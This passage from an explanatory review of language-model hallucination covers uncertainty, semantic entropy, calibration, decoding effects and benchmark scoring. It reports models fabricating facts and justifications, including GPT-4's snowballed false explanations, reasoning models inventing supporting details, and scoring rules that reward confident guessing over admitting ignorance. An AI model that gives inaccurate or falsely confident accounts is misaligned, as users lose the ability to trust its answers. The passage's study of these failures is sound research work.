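When asked about 600 subjects that were not in its training articles, the largest PleIAs model declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% of the familiar subjects. It declined so often because a fifth of its training questions were designed to produce a refusal, a correction or a cautious reply. When it did answer, 62% of its checkable claims were true, compared with 82% for familiar subjects. So training on a restricted set of sources did not stop it from inventing things about subjects outside that set. The experiment only approximates the replacement test, because the training text may contain mistakes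 by the models that wrote it.

One result from frontier models seems to count against the emphasis on rare facts. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examined how often models invent code numbers when matching medical terms to SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts. Models were almost as likely to invent a code for a common concept as for a rare one (correlation −0.04). But the frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, not from the models' training text. Doctors may write "hypertension" every day without ever writing its code number, so a common concept can have a code that a model has rarely seen.

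## What model uncertainty is, and whether a model can detect its own

A model that has not seen, stored or recalled a fact can still avoid a false answer by declining to give one. To do that reliably, it needs a signal that separates the questions it will probably get right from the rest. That signal could come from its probabilities, from what it writes when asked how sure it is, or from the activity inside its network.

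### Missing knowledge and unclear questions

OpenAI calls uncertainty epistemic when the training data lacks the necessary knowledge, such as a birthday that no document mentions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the situation. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. A model that had learned everything about both could still make this mistake, because the user didn't say which one they meant.

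Each case needs a different response. An assistant that doesn't know someone's birthday should search for it or say so, but if the question is unclear, it should ask what the user means. The question about PGGB may have involved both problems.

It can be hard to tell from a model's answers whether it lacks knowledge. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) credits Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number (one that is not prime) between 1 and 100. A model that knew what composite numbers are could give a different answer every time and always be right, but one that picked whole numbers at random would also be right about three times in four.

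### Two models with the same gap

OpenAI imagines two similar models. Model A signals when it is unsure and never hallucinates, while Model B never signals doubt and always guesses. Suppose neither has any information about a certain person's birthday, so both give each of the 365 dates the same probability. Model A replies that it doesn't know, while Model B answers with a date that has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. The models are equally uncertain, so uncertainty alone can't explain why only Model B fabricates. Bad data can't explain the difference either, because both models could have had the same pretraining text.

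But uncertainty still matters, because Model B would have answered correctly if it had learned the date. Its false answer required both the missing fact and the tendency to answer anyway. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes a common explanation of this kind, in which models answer questions beyond their knowledge because training rewards fluent answers more than well-judged abstention.

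Someone who thinks uncertainty is the real cause could object that Model A may be impossible to build. If nothing in a model distinguished its guesses from its knowledge, developers could stop the guesses only by making it decline every question. So the argument depends on whether real models contain a usable signal of when they are guessing.

### From wordings to semantic entropy

An obvious measure of a model's uncertainty is the probability of its answer, which may be split among several wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model may answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these have probabilities of 30%, 25% and 15%, the model will give an answer meaning Paris 70% of the time. Whether that 70% is also a good estimate of the chance that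 the answer is true depends on the model's calibration.

Farquhar and colleagues measure how much a model's answers to the same question, such as when a minor painter was born, vary in meaning. They call this measure semantic entropy.

1. A program puts the question to the model ten times, with a temperature high enough for the answers to differ.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "She was born in 1871" and "Her birth year was 1871" do. A language model, or a smaller program trained to recognize implication, makes this comparison.
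3. It works out each group's share of the answers. Here five answers give 1871, three give 1817 and two give 1873, so the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.
4. It calculates the entropy of those shares:

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

H is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, H is 0, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is ln 10, or about 2.30. Without the grouping, ten different sentences that all gave 1871 would also score 2.30, so differences in phrasing would count as uncertainty. This version uses only the text of the answers. The standard version also uses the model's probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well.

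The researchers tested the method on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using trivia, biomedical questions, search queries and arithmetic problems. In different samples, one model said that the protein STARD10 regulates cell growth signals, the cell's internal skeleton, or the exchange of DNA between chromosomes. STARD10 actually transports lipids.

The evaluation used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for an entropy based on exact wordings. A score of 0.79 is useful but far from perfect, because it means about one such pair in five is ranked in the wrong order.

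Some of the mistakes come from the grouping. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The program treated these as different meanings, so it flagged a correct answer.

Longer texts need an extra step, because a second biography of the same person may cover different events. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then compared three new answers to each question with the original claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

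### Calibration before and after later training

Semantic entropy ranks answers from more to less doubtful, but it doesn't give the probability that an answer is right. Researchers assess such probabilities by measuring calibration, often with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by the probability the model gave them, find the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model gives 60 of its 100 answers a probability of 90% and gets 48 of them (80%) right. It gives the other 40 a probability of 50% and gets 22 (55%) right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 points.

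Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that the early models T5, BART and GPT-2 were not well calibrated when answering questions. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found good calibration on a wide range of multiple-choice questions in base models with up to 52 billion parameters, and the larger models generally did better. This calibration depended on showing the model lettered options, so that each answer was a single token. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse.

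OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model's probabilities closely matched its share of right answers, but those of the post-trained model did not. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern on MMLU in six newer models:

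| Model | Right answers, base | Right answers, assistant | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 69% | 7 points | 17 points |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 79% | 6 points | 11 points |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 73% | 4 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 83% | 4 points | 14 points |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 58% | 6 points | 42 points |
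| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 74% | 10 points | 25 points |

Every assistant answered more questions correctly than its base model, but its probabilities were a worse guide to which answers were right. Calibration error rose by an average of 16 points. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the assistants without the usual chat format, which marks who wrote each message, about 13 points of that increase remained, so most of it came from the later training itself.

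Each answer on a multiple-choice test is a letter, so the same answer can't be worded in different ways. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each open question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics. Base models that answered without first writing out their reasoning were nearly always well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters.

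Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with an argument much like the one for δ. If a model's main answers were right less often than their probabilities implied, lowering those probabilities would reduce the training penalty. Pretraining should therefore make that correction if the network can learn it easily. But the correction has to start with the first word, so before writing any answer, the network needs some internal estimate of which answers it is likely to reach.

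That is easier for a capital city than for a mathematics problem with many steps. As the argument predicts, base models that wrote out their reasoning were poorly calibrated on mathematics. They were underconfident on school-level problems, where the most common answer was almost always right but many samples disagreed with it. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict the spread of a model's final answers directly from the question. The models for which this worked best were also the best calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues proved only parts of the argument formally, so much of the support for it comes from the experiments.

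Calibration also depends on the type of training that follows pretraining. In a comparison of three versions of a Mistral model, the base version and one fine-tuned to imitate example answers were better calibrated than one further trained on preferences between answers. Unlike preference training, imitation uses the same penalty as pretraining, which favours accurate probabilities.

A model's probabilities can be poorly calibrated and still contain useful information. Kadavath and colleagues found that an assistant's probabilities looked much too extreme, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. At that setting, a split of 99% to 1% between two options becomes about 86% to 14%. The order of the options stays the same, so the adjustment can only help if the original probabilities are informative. The researchers warn that more intensive training might cause damage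 that this adjustment couldn't repair.

A statistical correction can make the confidence scores of later commercial models fairly accurate. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave a confidence of exactly 100% on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. After correction, the average calibration error across models was below 5 points on most benchmarks. Discarding every answer with a corrected confidence below 90% would leave an error rate of roughly 10% or less. A separate program can thus bring a model like Model B closer to Model A without retraining it, at least on questions similar to those used for the correction.

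### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues also showed base models their own answers and asked whether each was true or false. They scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the reply "True". Without worked examples, this probability usually stayed close to 50%. It separated right answers from wrong ones much better with 20 examples, especially when the model also saw five of its own sampled answers to the question.

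They then trained a model to estimate, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. For each trivia question they collected 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. On new trivia questions the AUROC was 0.86. On other tasks the same model scored 0.93 for arithmetic, 0.69 for writing Python functions and 0.61 for completing stories, but its estimates on these tasks were often poorly calibrated.

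The model may have learned which questions are hard for everyone rather than how to detect its own gaps. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own results slightly better than the other's, so some of the signal is specific to the model.

Users are more likely to ask an assistant for a percentage, but the percentages it gives are poorly calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the four options for each question one at a time and asked how likely each was to be correct. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that always answered "90%" would have a calibration error of 65 percentage points. Four of the six assistants had errors at least that large, which suggests they gave a high percentage to almost any option.

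The assistants' confidence also depended on who appeared to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed an option in the assistant's own message, the models rated it an average of 16 to 27 points higher than when the same option appeared in the user's message. The size of the gap depended on how the researchers measured confidence. Many of these options were wrong answers that the model would not have chosen itself, so the assistant label alone raised its confidence. The base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested had no explicit way to tell their own text from other people's, whereas a chat format provides one.

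Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the assistant's answer as the user's before asking the model to rate its confidence in it. This made the ratings more accurate. But the models were already overconfident, so any change that lowered their confidence in every answer would probably have helped, even if it did nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Familiar names and unknown facts

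Some of the signal may be in the network before the model writes an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for it with sparse autoencoders, programs that break a network's internal activity into many simpler patterns. They found patterns that indicate whether the model recognizes a name, such as an athlete's or a film's, as one it can recall facts about.

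Changing these patterns altered whether the chat model refused to reply, which is evidence that they play a causal role. Ferrando and colleagues had found the patterns in the base model, so they suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. They also found early evidence that the patterns interfere with the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the point where the model writes its answer.

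If an assistant declines to answer when a name is unfamiliar and answers when it is familiar, it should do well as long as it has also learned the relevant facts about familiar names. It could fabricate when it recognizes the name but hasn't learned the particular fact. Adam Kalai's name appears on many papers, for example, but far fewer pages give the title of his dissertation, and three assistants each invented one. Recognizing his name may have been enough to make them answer, though this is only a conjecture about those three assistants.

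A signal about the name is also too coarse for many tasks. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether code it had written was correct. In the best settings, they reached an AUROC of 0.90 on a set of programming problems, but they often performed worse in other settings, especially on tasks closer to real software projects. For code known to be wrong, the classifiers placed the point of failure among their top three candidates 81% of the time.

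Farquhar and colleagues found a similar weakness in a classifier that read internal activity. It did worse when the test questions differed from its training questions, and semantic entropy, which needs no training examples, did better overall. In both studies, a separate program read the signal after somebody had labelled earlier answers as right or wrong. The activity can contain information about errors without the assistant using it to decide what to write. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that good calibration does not automatically reach the user.

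### Errors made with high certainty

Language models sometimes assign a high probability to a false answer. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability, so nearly half of those answers were wrong. A rule to abstain below 90% would not have blocked any of these errors.

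Sampling can't expose an error that the model makes every time. The semantic entropy is 0 whether all ten answers give the painter's birth year as 1817 or all ten give 1871. Farquhar acknowledged this in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Widespread misconceptions are the clearest example, but bad data is not the only possible source of such errors. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, a small model gave confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data.

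Overconfidence from later training could also hide errors that sampling would otherwise reveal. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a wrong answer a probability of 86%. Ten samples will all give that answer only about 22% of the time, so they will usually show some disagreement. If later training raises the probability to 99%, all ten will agree about 90% of the time. The problem is not always this severe, since Farquhar and colleagues got their AUROC of 0.79 from models that had already been through such training.

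It is uncertain how common consistent errors are. Farquhar and colleagues argue that arbitrary errors must be a large share of the total, because semantic entropy detects only arbitrary errors and yet outperformed methods that can detect other kinds. But the models they tested are several generations old, and Hron and colleagues found that the remaining errors of larger models were harder to detect.

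Uncertainty doesn't always lead to fabrication, as the two imagined models show, and GPT-3.5's medical answers show that a model can be wrong with hardly any uncertainty in its probabilities. Fabrication doesn't require a gap in stored knowledge either, since the frontier models that Calderon and colleagues tested often failed to recall facts they had stored. Abstaining whenever the samples disagree would prevent many arbitrary guesses, but the assistant would still give a false birth year if all ten samples agreed on it.

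## How the method of choosing words affects fabrication

After a model computes probabilities for the next word, a decoding program picks one, and the same probabilities can lead to a true answer or a false one depending on how it picks. Developers can change the decoding without changing the training text or the model, so bad data alone can't explain any errors that disappear when they do.

### Greedy choice, temperature and cut-offs

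Suppose a user asks when a small railway station opened, and the model gives a probability of 45% to 1887, 30% to 1878, 15% to 1897 and 10% to 1881. (The numbers are invented, and each year counts as one token.) The simplest method, greedy choice, always takes the most probable token, here 1887. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it gives 1887 in 45% of answers.

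Temperature changes the probabilities before sampling. The model computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for every token i, and a formula set out in *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Using any other temperature is equivalent to raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares them, so 0.45 becomes 0.2025, which is 62% of the new total of 0.325. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so "temperature zero" means greedy choice.

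Two further methods discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For the railway station, the methods give these chances (rounded):

| Method | 1887 | 1878 | 1897 | 1881 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, T = 1 | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
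| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 62% | 28% | 7% | 3% |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 35% | 28% | 20% | 16% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| Greedy choice | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### When the likeliest answer is true, and when it is false

As with the painter's birth year, always choosing the most likely answer helps only when that answer is true. Lowering the temperature has the same effect, but gradually. If the station opened in 1887, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cuts the share of false answers from 55% to 38%.

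If the station opened in 1878, the same change reduces the share of right answers from 30% to 28%. Top-k sampling with k = 2 raises the share to 40%, but it would rule out the right answer if the station had opened in 1897. The decoding program has only the probabilities as input, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) measured how often sampling makes a model miss questions it has already answered correctly. The researchers asked each model these questions ten more times at various temperatures. Every model's accuracy fell as the temperature rose. Small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o mini and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters lost less. Because the test left out questions the models had first got wrong, it could not show cases where a low temperature makes a model repeat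 a wrong answer.

Hron and colleagues trained models only on facts from a knowledge graph, and their results allow a rough comparison of the two failures. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut their best model's fabrication about facts in its training set from about 5% to about 1.5%. The parameters and training data stayed the same, so random picking accounted for roughly 70% of the errors. In the remaining 1.5% of cases, the model's most likely answer was false, although the training set contained a true one.

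With this improvement, the model gave fewer of the possible correct answers. Hron and colleagues remark that "an easy way to hallucinate less is to make fewer claims". Many questions in the graph have several right answers, such as the tracks on an album. The researchers generated 16 answers to each question and counted how many of the valid ones appeared at least once. At temperature zero all 16 answers are the same, so the model names only one track.

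### A birthday at temperature zero

Now suppose the question is about the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text. The model gives 14 March a probability of 0.28%, for no good reason, and each of the other 364 dates about 0.274%. Greedy choice produces "14 March" every time the user asks, and that answer has about one chance in 365 of being right.

Sampling is wrong just as often, but repeated samples can show that the model is guessing. Three samples from such a distribution will all be different about 99% of the time, much like the three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday. Even at a temperature of 0.1, 14 March would have a probability of only 0.34%, so the dates would still vary. Its lead over the other dates is so small that the model would give it every time only at temperatures very close to zero.

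At temperature zero, a model repeats the same answer even when its probabilities are almost flat. A user who asks for a date three times and gets the same one may well take the agreement as confirmation, but it is no evidence that the date is true, because the program is deterministic at that setting. Consistency checks already miss confident errors, as Pesaranghader and Li note in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), and at temperature zero they miss uncertain ones too.

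### Tests on recent models

Developers often set the temperature to zero when they want factual answers, but this made little difference in tests in 2026. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models hard questions about law, research, medicine and programming, with two follow-up questions in each conversation. In the first three subjects they required citations, and a judging program looked up the sources and checked whether they supported the claims. In programming, it looked for invented packages and functions.

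Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average fabrication rate of 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1. The open model GLM-4.7's rate was 77.1% at 0, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1. These rates are high because Fan and colleagues chose questions that call for obscure details, so they don't show how often the models fabricate in everyday use. Because the details are obscure, most of the errors may resemble the birthday more than the station that opened in 1887, which would explain why temperature had so little effect.

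Fan and colleagues varied the temperature for only these two models. OpenAI does not let users change it for the GPT-5 models in the study, and Google recommends leaving Gemini 3's temperature at 1, warning that lower values may cause looping or worse reasoning.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Roig generated documents from a database of invented facts and included questions about people and things that none of the documents mentioned, so any specific answer to these was a fabrication. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and the least fabrication in 47%.

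Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase fabrication for most models, but this compares zero with the best of three other settings. Zero came out best 47% of the time. If temperature made no difference, it would do so about a quarter of the time, so the result is, if anything, slightly in zero's favour. The effect is small either way. With the shortest documents, a typical model's overall accuracy differed by about 2 percentage points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70 points.

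Greedy choice had a clearer drawback in the same test. With long documents, some models fell into endless loops much more often at temperature zero, in one case 48 times as often as at temperature 1. This is probably because once a phrase makes its own repetition the most likely continuation, greedy choice keeps repeating it, whereas sampling will eventually pick another word.

Older models can be more sensitive to temperature. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores changed by no more than about 0.02 between temperatures 0 and 1, but the score of Falcon-7B, an older model, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one set of questions.

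### Commitment to earlier words

Choosing the most likely next word at each step can miss the most likely complete answer. Suppose that when a user asks for the unknown birthday, the model gives a 40% probability to the reply "I don't know" and 60% to replies that begin "She was born on". Greedy choice takes the second opening, which then requires a date, and the program picks 14 March. The probability of that complete answer was 60% of 0.28%, or about 0.17%. The program has therefore given a date that is almost certainly false, even though "I don't know" was by far the most likely reply.

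Beam search can avoid this because it keeps several partial answers and compares their total probabilities. If it keeps both openings, "I don't know" will have the higher total once the date has been added to the other one. Beam search helps here only because the model already gave "I don't know" a high probability as a single reply.

A model's first words can also lead it to give a false explanation. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 500 questions of each of three types. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before writing any working. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and explained that 13 ×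 745 equals 9677, when the product is 9685. When asked separately, it answered correctly that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. A network of this type can't test a large number for primality in the single step that produces its first word, so it has to guess. The guess then becomes part of the text it continues, and in ordinary writing, a "No" is usually followed by reasons for "no". In separate conversations, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false supporting claims as false, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The errors they recognized therefore did not come from a missing fact or from a false one in the training text.

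All the claims the models checked were false, so a tendency to answer "no" would have raised those percentages. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, because the models' original mistakes on the senator and flight questions were "yes" answers. Every question of a given type also had the same correct answer, so GPT-4's overall accuracy of 17% partly reflects a preference for the wrong word and is a poor measure of its ability.

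Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 left error rates about as high. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that top-k and top-p sampling would not help either, because they only narrow the choice of words further. They could not test beam search because OpenAI's service did not support it. Asking the models to think step by step did help, removing the errors about senators and cutting the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights.

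### What reasoning models have changed

Reasoning models now write out their working before answering, without being told to, so they no longer have to commit to an answer with their first word. The benefit varies by model. On Fan and colleagues' legal questions, GPT-5.2 fabricated 46.4% of its claims with reasoning switched off and 25.7% at the highest setting. But across all four subjects, DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one, fabricating 76.8% of its claims compared with 75.8%.

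An early error in a model's working can shape everything after it. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined 484 wrong answers that four models gave to mathematics problems and attributed 89% of them to an early wrong step from which the model never recovered. For the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, the share was 80%. These figures cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how often a model makes an early mistake and corrects it.

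Something similar can happen with facts. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b considered a few possibilities at a low reasoning setting and then declined to answer. At a higher setting, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" without any new evidence. Longer reasoning also tended to repeat the false answer and add invented details to support it. However, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has stored.

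The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether reasoning models fabricate more than other models, and that the answer seems to depend on how developers trained them.

### Exposure bias

In training, a language model continues text written by other people, but in use it also continues its own. This mismatch, called exposure bias, could make the model's early mistakes harder to correct. If the training text rarely shows how a writer continues after stating a wrong date, the model will have learned little about how to recover from one.

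*Generalization in Generation* (2019) argues that this is a failure to generalize. A large enough model trained in the usual way could match its training text perfectly, and its output would then look just like that text. Real models fall short of this, but researchers disagree about how much the shortfall matters. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) cites studies on both sides and presents evidence that errors do accumulate. It also shows that the standard measure of a model's predictions misses this accumulation, because it always gives the model the correct preceding words.

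*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) studied a small model trained to imitate a larger one that handles both images and text. It added up the word-by-word differences between the two models' predictions. The total was larger when the small model continued its own text than when it continued the reference text, and the gap grew as the text got longer. This total measures disagreement between the two models rather than false statements.

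Errors can carry over between messages too. In *HalluHard*, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer about research reappeared in later answers. A model might have produced the same reference again without the earlier message, so this is only suggestive. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) provides stronger evidence from a task with many steps. Removing older messages from the prompt also removed many of the model's past errors, and the model then stayed accurate for longer. Telling it to check its own work did not fully solve the problem.

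Zhang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on examples that give a wrong solution, admit the mistake and then correct it. These examples deliberately include false statements, so requiring all training text to be true would exclude a possible remedy. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on scores for its own output, also reduces the mismatch.

### The effect of length

A longer answer has more chances for error even if no mistake leads to another. If an answer makes n independent claims and each is true with probability r, the chance that all of them are true is rⁿ. If r is 95%, that chance is about 60% for ten claims, 36% for twenty, and 8% for fifty. For a ten-claim answer to have a 95% chance of containing no error, each claim would have to be about 99.5% likely to be true.

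The claims in a real answer are rarely independent. A biography that mixes up two people with the same name may get dates, jobs and publications wrong together. In the extreme case, 5% of answers would be entirely false and 95% entirely true, compared with the 60% that were free of errors in the example, though each claim would still be 95% reliable on average.

A model can produce more false statements without becoming less reliable per claim. On the legal questions in *HalluHard*, about 46% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims were fabricated at low reasoning effort and 45% at high effort. But its answers at high effort were more detailed, and the number of claims in the sample rose from 1,184 to 1,454, including an increase in fabricated claims from about 550 to 650.

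### Whether decoding is a root cause

Lamba and colleagues count the decoding method and the random choice of tokens among the causes of hallucination. OpenAI argues that, statistically, generating text word by word is no more significant than the fact that people speak one word at a time. Its lower bound on the error rate applies equally to programs that pick whole sentences at once.

In the "I don't know" example, a program that sampled whole replies at a temperature of 1 would give a date 60% of the time, exactly as often as one that sampled word by word. But a program that always chose the most likely whole reply would abstain, while greedy choice gives a date. Generating word by word therefore doesn't change the results of ordinary sampling, but it can greatly change the results of methods that look for the most likely text.

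OpenAI also qualifies its claim with the words "ignoring computation", and the prime number example shows why. GPT-4 could often reject a false factor when asked about it separately, but it had already given its answer before doing any working. Better data would not have prevented these errors, because they were caused by the order in which GPT-4 produced the words.

Decoding is a less plausible root cause of errors about obscure facts, because temperature had little effect on recent models' results. No decoding method could have found Adam Kalai's birthday in probabilities that contained no information about it. Choosing "I don't know" would have avoided all three wrong dates, but a decoding method could have done that only if training had made the reply likely enough.

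## How later training and scoring reward guessing

Most popular tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why fabrication persists even though developers have found many ways to reduce it. Test scores can shape a model because developers tend to keep the version that scores better, and because reinforcement learning raises the score directly.

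### Why a guess can't lose

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Let r be the probability that the model's best guess is right. The expected scores are

guessing: r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0 = r

abstaining: 0

On average, guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever r, the chance that the guess is right, is above zero, and the same when r is zero. For an unknown birthday, r is 1/365. On 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses would average about 3 points and 997 false answers. The test would still rank it above a model that always abstains, which gets no points but makes no false statements.

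Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the test-taker has about the right answer. If one of finitely many plausible answers is right, at least one must have a probability above zero, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. Model B, which always guesses, will therefore outscore the honest Model A on average, although A is more reliable.

A model with a perfect estimate of its chances still gains by guessing, so better calibration doesn't remove the incentive to guess. More knowledge doesn't remove it either, as long as there are still questions the model can't answer.

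### Penalties and thresholds

Now suppose the test deducts L points for each false answer. The expected score for guessing becomes

r − (1 − r) × L

This is above zero when r + rL is greater than L, which means

r > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is a threshold, t. If L is 1, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. If L is 3, the threshold is 75%, and if L is 9, it is 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, as in the proof above. The expected scores for a guess show how quickly the incentive changes:

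| Chance of being right | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75, a guess is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above 75%. To convert one system to the other, subtract t from every score and divide by 1 − t. A right answer still scores 1, an abstention now scores 0, and an error scores −t/(1 − t), which is −3 when t is 0.75. (OpenAI's 2025 preprint gives the wrong penalty for this threshold.)

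No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the safe load of an elevator, so they propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. For example, the rule might be that right answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, with an instruction to abstain if the model is less than 50% likely to be right. If wrong answers carried no penalty, the instruction would be to make a best guess. Students usually know how an exam penalizes wrong answers, and a model likewise needs to be told the penalty before it can adjust to it.

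The threshold also works only if the model can estimate r accurately. Post-training often makes models overconfident, as the comparisons of base models and assistants showed. If a model gives a guess a 90% chance of being correct when the true chance is 60%, it will answer under a penalty of 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per guess.

### Ten popular tests

To find out how common this incentive is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests that appeared on four leading leaderboards in June 2025. They include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (real software problems to fix), and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields). Nine of the ten give "I don't know" essentially no credit. On SWE-bench, for example, a faulty repair gets the same score as "I don't know."

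The exception is WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore get some credit, but less than a helpful-looking answer with an invented detail. Models that grade answers can also make mistakes, sometimes accepting long but wrong solutions even in mathematics.

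Some tests did reward abstention. One test of social bias includes questions whose right answer is "unknown" because the text doesn't identify who committed a crime. But a leaderboard can show only a few of the hundreds of available tests, and the ones on these leaderboards mostly rewarded guessing. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which doesn't measure fabrication.

### Two models on one test

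Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the choice of score matters. Kalai and colleagues asked OpenAI's o4-mini and its successor GPT-5-mini the questions, first without mentioning how they would score the answers. They then told the models to make their best guess because only right answers would count.

| Model and instruction | Right | False | Not answered |
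|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no scoring rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

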